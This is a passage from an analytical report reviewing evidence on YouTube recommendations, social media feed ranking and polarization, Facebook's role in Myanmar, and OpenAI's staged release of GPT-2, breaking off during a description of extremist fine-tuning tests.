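The method has a weakness, because real people found some of their videos through recommendations. The formula therefore counts their choices among the videos YouTube offered as preference. A person who always picked the most extreme suggestion would seem to have a strong preference, even if YouTube had recommended every video they watched. The study is strong evidence that recent recommendations do not push passive viewers toward extreme videos, but weaker evidence that they have no effect on people looking for extreme material.

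### Four experiments on opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change what people believe, which none of the studies above did. They built a website that resembled YouTube, stocked it with real videos and recommendations, and altered more than 130,000 recommendations across four experiments with a total of 8,883 American participants. The first experiment, in 2021, was about gun control, and the other three, in 2022 and 2024, were about the minimum wage.

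In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again right after, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

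With slanted recommendations, liberals chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. The slant had no consistent effect on opinions, trust in the media or affective polarization. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy score. Data from the first experiment rule out a shift of more than 0.04 among conservatives, which is equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

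The third experiment produced two exceptions. Slanted recommendations made views more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The second experiment, on the same topic, detected neither effect, but it had fewer participants. These may be chance results, or small real effects detectable only in the largest sample.

The experiments also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism, which implies that more one-sided recommendations keep people watching. Slanted recommendations kept moderates who began with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, but made moderates who began with a conservative video leave 4.9 minutes earlier in another. People sometimes stop watching when they dislike what a site offers, so pushing everyone toward extremes could reduce the watch time that the system is meant to maximize.

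The first three experiments tested filter bubbles, because the real recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected did not become more extreme, and those that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate. To test a rabbit hole, the researchers constructed fixed sequences of videos for the fourth experiment. Participants watched videos from one side that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on opinions. Moderates moved slightly toward the side whose videos they watched, whether or not the videos became more extreme. This was the most direct test of Tufekci's claim, but also the smallest experiment, with 1,032 participants divided among several groups.

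### The burden of proof

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who say that algorithms polarize. One objection is that they tested 23 minutes of viewing, while Tufekci described a process that could take months or years. They reply that 23 minutes is long for such research. In comparable experiments that *PNAS* published over a decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some of them changed people's views on entrenched issues such as immigration.

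That comparison is less favorable than it looks, because persuasion experiments usually compare people who saw a message with people who did not. In the first three YouTube experiments, both groups watched political videos, and only the mix differed. Participants chose at most four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is roughly a quarter to half of one video, or one to two minutes of viewing. The fourth experiment had a stronger contrast but still lasted only one session.

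Small effects build up over time only if they last from one session to the next. Suppose one session moved a person by 0.01 on the policy score, too little for these experiments to detect. If the effect were permanent, thirty sessions would move the person by 0.3, nearly a third of the scale. If it faded within a day or two, thirty weekly sessions would leave almost nothing. Liu and colleagues measured opinions only once after the videos, so they can't tell which case is right. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompts led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes. That result is some evidence against accumulation, although the experiment tested a push toward balance rather than extremes.

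For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again in August 2022. They asked, for instance, whether people would support a group that sometimes broke the law for a cause they believed in. They then compared the videos watched by 52 people whose answers became much more extreme with those watched by 286 people whose answers stayed about the same. Language expressing grievance was 13% more common in the videos the first group watched, and angry language was 7% more common.

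But these people watched less angry and aggrieved material as the year went on, whereas a rabbit hole would have led them to watch more. The study has no record of what YouTube recommended, and people who are becoming more extreme for other reasons may like angrier videos. The reported statistical significance is also unreliable, because the researchers drew many thousands of samples from the viewing of 52 people and tested them as if they were independent.

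The experiments also cannot detect a large effect on very few people. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in a thousand by half the scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average would shift by 0.0005, one-fortieth of the smallest effect that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. Yet one in a thousand of YouTube's 2.1 billion monthly users is about two million people. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues also avoided showing people white nationalist or anti-vaccine videos, which are closer to what worried Tufekci.

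Anyone who claims that recommendations quickly change the political opinions of ordinary viewers now bears the burden of proof. Tufekci's article contained no evidence about opinions. But the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure, or about the few people most open to extreme ideas.

### YouTube's change of 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube left the videos on the site and could still recommend them to the channels' subscribers. In December 2019 the company reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that it had made more than 30 changes, and that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels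 they did not subscribe to.

If that figure is right, recommendations produced more than three times as much of this viewing in January as in the fall. That supports Tufekci's and Chaslot's complaint that YouTube was promoting such material. However, borderline content made up only a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked the company's figures with data on users' behavior, though simulations by other researchers also found that problematic videos became less common in recommendations.

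Before Tufekci's article appeared in 2018, YouTube had also restricted some of the material she saw in 2016. In 2017 it limited recommendations of supremacist videos, which, together with other restrictions, cut views of them by an average of 80%, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*.

These changes make the original claim hard to score, because most of the good evidence describes the later system.

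| Evidence | Period | Relation to the January 2019 change |
|---|---|---|
| Comments collected by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | 2006 to 2018 | Before |
| Hosseinmardi's earlier browsing study | 2016 to 2019 | Mostly before |
| Recommendations collected by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May to July 2019 | After |
| Browsing and recommendations recorded by Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | After |
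| Viewing histories used by Hosseinmardi and colleagues for automated accounts | October 2021 to December 2022 | After |
| Experiments by Liu and colleagues | June 2021 to May 2024 | After |

Liu and colleagues tested recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so their results also provide some evidence of how an older, more slanted system might have affected opinions in a single session.

The prediction may have helped prevent the harm it described, since YouTube's changes targeted a specific step toward that harm. A better test would check whether viewers became more extreme in countries where YouTube made the changes later. Such a comparison was possible because YouTube began in the United States and had only started extending the changes to markets such as Brazil, France and Germany by December 2019. But the browsing studies and experiments described here covered only Americans.

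The claim that YouTube leads typical viewers to increasingly extreme videos did not hold up for the years after 2019. YouTube still helps people who already watch extremist channels find more of them. In 2020, 41% of the recommendations beside extremist videos were for other extremist videos. As Tech Policy Press points out, better recommendations have not stopped YouTube from being a major site for political extremism, but that does not show that the algorithm created the audience for it.

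The evidence shows that from 2016 to 2018 people moved toward far-right channels and YouTube recommended more borderline material than it did later, but not that the recommendations caused the movement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that researchers cannot obtain the full history of YouTube's recommendations, so the causal claim can't be tested for those years unless the company releases its records.

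## Experiments on social media feeds and polarization, 2020 to 2026

Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until July 2023) rank posts largely by engagement, meaning how likely each user is to click on, like, share or reply to them. Critics predicted that this ranking would divide whole societies. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Senate that the company's products stoke division and weaken democracy, and that engagement-based ranking was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia.

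The prediction rests on a feedback loop like the one Chaslot described at YouTube, but with reactions instead of watch time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that sensational posts and posts hostile to the other side attract more reactions. The system therefore shows more of them. Readers become more hostile and react to more such posts, while politicians and journalists learn that hostility gets attention. The critics rarely said how much more polarized societies would become, or by when, but researchers can test the early steps of the loop by changing what people see in their feeds.

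### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments came from a partnership between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. For three months from September 24, 2020, the researchers altered the feeds of Americans who had agreed to take part, and surveyed them before and after the presidential election.

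*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested an alternative to ranking, a feed that shows the newest posts first, with more than 20,000 users of each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement on policy or political knowledge.

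The chronological feed showed users fewer uncivil posts and more political ones. The effects of these two changes may have offset each other, so that result does not show whether hostile posts polarize people.

In a parallel experiment, Guess's team removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, suggested that the algorithm may not be to blame for American polarization.

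Nyhan and colleagues tested echo chambers more directly by ranking posts lower in the feed when they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. This cut the share of such posts from 53.7% to 36.2% but had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Posts from the opposing side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, filling less than half of the freed space, and posts from sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

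This changed the feed a lot but only slightly changed how much politics people read. On a typical day, participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political, and at that rate the 51 missing posts would have included three or four about politics. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues did not test increasing like-minded posts, which they warn might have had a stronger effect.

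Another experiment from the project, published in July 2026, targeted sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, as the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes, including polarization, changed on either platform. Such posts were already rare, so the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. But for the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. The researchers also detected no effect among heavy consumers, though those estimates were less precise.

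In an experiment published in 2024, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, paying some of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on affective polarization or disagreement on policy. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They add that a 2018 deactivation experiment did reduce political polarization.

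Deactivation experiments can't isolate the effect of feed ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose everything on it. In the French experiment in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, for instance, people who deactivated their accounts learned less about politics.

### The emergency measures of November 2020

Meta changed Facebook's ordinary feed while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" measures around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ordinary feed but did not report these measures. Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

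Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

A rough calculation suggests that the ranked feed would have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed even without the emergency measures. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's total by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units, without them, which is still 22% less than the chronological feed. The measures applied for only about half of the experiment, so the correction should be smaller.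 However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat fairly answers the general point, but it left out the change to the comparison feed partway through the experiment. The change matters for polarization because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one. If Facebook's normal ranking polarized people more, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of turning it off.

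The dispute is also about who controls the evidence. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics of the project object that the researchers relied on Meta's methods for classifying content and that the original papers did not explicitly mention the emergency measures. The 2026 paper on untrustworthy sources had 30 authors, 12 of whom were current or former Meta employees, according to UTS, and the project's independent evaluator had called the arrangement "independence by permission". None of this shows that the results are wrong, but outsiders could not have repeated the experiments, and Meta could change its algorithm during a study without telling the public.

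### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues avoided this dependence by collecting feeds directly from users. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers gathered the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order.

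Posts chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the reader's political opponents than posts in the chronological feed, and 0.47 more anger. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the algorithm's posts made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They rated the algorithm's political posts as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed, which suggests they did not want this material.

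Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the posts people said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make a feed less hostile but also narrow its range of views.

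William Brady and colleagues found similar amplification on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People using it came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party, but they didn't post, like or share differently.

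The third Bluesky feed limited the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Its users saw less outrage and, after the election, enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This suggests that a platform can reduce hostility without becoming less pleasant to use.

These results strongly support the first step of the loop, that engagement ranking shows people more hostile political material. The Facebook experiment also supports this, since its chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts. But Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each post, and those feelings may not last.

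### Removing hostile posts, or adding them

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how many hostile posts people saw on X. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight, which made up about 11% of the average feed.

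In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users took part in two parallel experiments. They used their normal feeds for three days, then altered feeds for seven. In one experiment, the extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

Afterwards, participants rated people in the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both effects could be close to zero, but ratings in the two experiments shifted in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

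Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with three years or more of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. This comparison indicates the size of the effects, but it doesn't mean they add up every week. If each week of extra hostile posts lowered people's ratings of the other party by another 2.5 degrees, the drop after a year would be 130 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect must therefore level off or fade, and the study did not follow people long enough to show which.

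People reacted more to political posts than to posts on other subjects, but they did not react more to the hostile posts than to moderate political ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility partly by promoting politics in general.

The extension required no help from X, which is a large advantage because platforms rarely agree to work with researchers (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*).

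Stray and colleagues used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones rated by a language model as likely to be valued by both Republicans and Democrats, and a third added news from 95 credible outlets.

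On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Participants spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit. The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. A platform that changed its own algorithm might therefore reduce polarization more.

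### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues studied X's algorithm as the company ran it. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

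Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions to the right. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off changed the same three answers by one percentage point or less, which was not distinguishable from zero.

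The researchers attribute the result to the algorithm's effect on whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of people new to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. X shows posts from followed accounts in both feeds, so people who switch the algorithm off still see posts from accounts it led them to follow.

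No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that the effect persists is indirect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to new material. They were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out differences in personality.

Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty. The change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. An algorithm that shifts only one side's views could widen disagreement on policy without making people dislike each other more.

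### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues | No Facebook or no Instagram | 6 weeks | None detected |
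| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations lower |

These results can all be right, because the experiments changed different parts of the feed. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, whatever the posts were about. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or by about one a day. Piccardi and colleagues moved a median of 22 hostile posts a day lower in each person's feed. If people are polarized by hostility toward opponents rather than by exposure to like-minded sources, Piccardi and colleagues' change should have had a much larger effect.

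The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. Political and social issues accounted for about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. A change to political posts therefore affects a larger share of their feeds than it would on Facebook, where most posts are about other topics.

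Small effects are also hard to detect. Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) reports the Bluesky experiment. In its published reviews, one referee noted that an earlier study of 17,635 people had found an effect on affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, which was among the larger effects in the field. By a common rule of thumb, a two-group experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.1 and nearly 18,000 for an effect of 0.03. Measuring people's attitudes beforehand reduces these numbers, but not enough to make small experiments reliable.

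Sample size therefore explains some null results but not all. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations within their sample. If their treatment had worked as well as the one in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, they would probably have detected the effect. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance, so the true effect of removing hostile posts may be less than 2 degrees.

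Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting effects explain the null results from Meta. If ranking changes whom people follow, and those accounts change their opinions, turning the ranking off years later will not undo either change. This explanation is plausible for opinions on policy and current events, but it doesn't account for the null results on affective polarization, which did not rise when people switched X's algorithm on.

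### What experiments on individuals cannot measure

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. A simple model shows what that leaves out:

dislike of opponents = *a* + *b* × (hostility in a person's own feed) + *c* × (average hostility in everyone's feeds)

Comparing people with different feeds measures *b* but not *c*, which covers effects that reach both groups, such as angrier speeches, television coverage of online fights, and conversations with friends who use the ordinary feed. If ranking barely affected readers directly but led politicians to campaign more aggressively, *b* would be near zero and *c* could be large. Economists call effects like *c* "general equilibrium" effects, and Milli and colleagues warn that the Meta experiments could not capture them.

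Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to ranking. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. Managers of one Polish party's social media accounts had told the company that the change led them to make 80% of their posts negative, up from half. This is one party's estimate of its own behavior, and negative posts do not necessarily make voters hate each other. But it suggests that ranking can affect politics by changing what parties post, an effect that experiments on individual users would not detect.

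Audiences can also change the ranking that later users see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't measure how strong the feedback is on a real platform, where people also encounter friends, entertainment and news from elsewhere.

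The experiments may also miss slow changes, since three months with a different feed may not undo years of earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether effects differed between people who had joined Facebook earlier and later, and found no difference. This is mild evidence against a large cumulative effect, although the test measured how people responded to a new feed, not how the old one had already changed them.

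The YouTube experiments could have missed a large effect on very few people, and for the same reason, experiments on feeds are almost useless for detecting effects on rare violence. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would commit political violence in a given year, and that a hostile feed doubles the rate. In a year-long experiment with 23,377 people split into two equal groups, researchers would expect about 0.1 attackers in one group and 0.2 in the other, so they would probably see none in either. In a country with 20 million users, the same feed would produce 200 additional attackers a year.

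### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

Myanmar is the most serious case of mass violence blamed on a social media platform. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred, in a country where most internet users knew little of the internet beyond Facebook. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective.

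There is strong evidence that Myanmar's military could use Facebook to spread propaganda, that it did so, and that it reached a large audience. Military personnel ran propaganda pages that posed as entertainment or news. In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the army and its supporters, which had almost 12 million followers in total. Later that year, after commissioning an outside assessment, the company agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

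It is much less clear how much of the damage Facebook caused. The army had also driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and it organized the 2017 campaign through its own chain of command. The UN mission said an independent investigation was still needed into how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2017 if Facebook had removed the propaganda earlier.

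Separating the effects of a platform's ranking from those of the platform itself is harder still. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. But followers of the army's pages would have seen their posts in a chronological feed too, so a finding that Facebook contributed to the violence doesn't establish that engagement ranking did.

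The American experiments provide almost no evidence about Myanmar, and a null result from them cannot show that the platform was safe there. Their participants were volunteers who lived in a country with many other sources of news, and they answered questions about parties and candidates. Meta also had fact-checkers and emergency measures ready for the 2020 US election. In Myanmar, the army was planning ethnic cleansing and spreading propaganda on the platform. Meta had employed very few people who could read Burmese in the years before the violence, so there were few moderators to remove the propaganda.

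### Polarization across ages and countries

Long-term trends provide a rough test of the prediction for whole societies. Stray and colleagues report that Americans' hostility toward the opposing party has risen by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The rise began well before Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so ranking cannot have started it, though it may have contributed later.

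In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. This was true of eight measures of polarization combined, and of seven of the eight individually. If the internet and social media were the main cause of polarization, it should have grown fastest among young adults, who used them most.

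This comparison is good evidence that social media was not the main cause of the rise in polarization up to that time, but it can't rule out a smaller contribution. Older people may have absorbed online hostility through television, another effect that reaches people whatever their own feed looks like. Many older people have also joined Facebook since the period the economists studied.

The same three economists later measured affective polarization in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. It rose most in the United States and by less in five other countries, and it fell in six, including Germany, Norway and Sweden. People in all 12 countries adopted the internet and social media, so the declines suggest that engagement ranking is not enough on its own to polarize a society. Ranking may still be more polarizing in countries with only two large parties or highly partisan television, and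 polarization might have fallen faster elsewhere without it. The data are too limited to test either possibility, because they cover only 12 countries and include only a few years of heavy social media use at the end of the period.

By the standards used for the earlier predictions, the claim that engagement ranking makes users more hostile to their opponents is partly borne out. Ranking on Twitter and Bluesky amplified hostile posts, and experiments that changed how many of these posts people saw shifted their feelings toward opponents by a degree or two. The broader prediction, that ranking would polarize societies in general, is not borne out for the wealthy democracies that Boxell and colleagues studied. It remains unknown how much ranking added to polarization in the United States or contributed to the violence in Myanmar.

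## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research lab in San Francisco, warned about GPT-2. Almost nobody outside the lab had tried the program, whereas the predictions about feeds concerned software that millions of people already used.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. When given a prompt about a stolen train carriage of nuclear material, it wrote a news story with quotes from a made-up energy secretary. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible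 events, such as fires burning under water.

Labs usually published language models in full. In 2019, OpenAI released only a version of GPT-2 about 8% the size of the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

### How a warning became a forecast

OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using models like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing private information such as passwords). It gave no date, scale or probability for any of these harms, so they were warnings rather than forecasts. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

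Headline writers were less tentative, and TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* is typical. It implies that somebody had concluded that releasing GPT-2 would cause serious harm, which is close to a forecast. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI representatives later said they had not meant journalists to think the model was known to be dangerous, only that the lab was not sure it was safe. They also said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

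OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion. It had emailed selected journalists in advance, and The Next Web complained that the email mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing AI models in general. David Luan, an OpenAI vice president, told *Wired* that a malicious person could use GPT-2 to "generate high-quality fake news", according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*

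The clearest forecast came from Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that he was sure people would use the model maliciously, and he thought a foreign government's disinformation campaign was the most likely case. He could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because release would bring the misuse sooner but withholding it would leave the public with weaker defenses and less understanding of the technology.

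### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 while watching for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI employees, describes the process.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI examined before or alongside the release |
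|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The quality of GPT-2's text and its possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Talk of misuse on public forums, ease of use, and how soon others could build a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Whether readers believed generated news, how well software could detect it, and how many groups had copied GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Extremist propaganda from retrained models, a second test of readers, a better detector, and further signs of misuse |

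OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions under legal agreements. In May, it published about 250,000 sample texts from each version so that others could work on detecting machine-written text.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as government-sponsored ones. They found people discussing misuse on the forums but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The discussion had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues thought news coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so the publicity may have briefly attracted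 the people OpenAI was worried about.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. Because amateurs tend to discuss their plans in public and governments do not, this finding is fairly informative about misuse by amateurs but provides little evidence about misuse by governments. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not know what those governments had done with them.

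### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. They had each version of the model write 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article and kept the three or four most readable. Readers judged the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In August OpenAI reported a comparison less favorable to GPT-2, in which 72% of one group of readers found the generated stories credible and 83% found the real ones credible.

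A mass campaign would want to avoid the labor of choosing the best stories by hand, so in a second test Kreps and McCain used 300 stories from each version and let software remove obvious flaws such as stray advertisements. All the stories began with the first sentence of an article about North Korea. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on separate scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a score from 1 to 10.

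The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model, or about 3 out of 4 on each question. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written the text. Many explained away mistakes because the story seemed plausible overall, though one reader objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars.

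OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. The gap was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. The full model also received more of the highest scores, which matters if a propagandist can pick the best stories. More importantly, the test measured whether people found one story credible, not whether it changed their views on North Korea or anything else.

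### Propaganda and detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism checked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) to produce separate models for white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They then prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, to see whether the argument held together.

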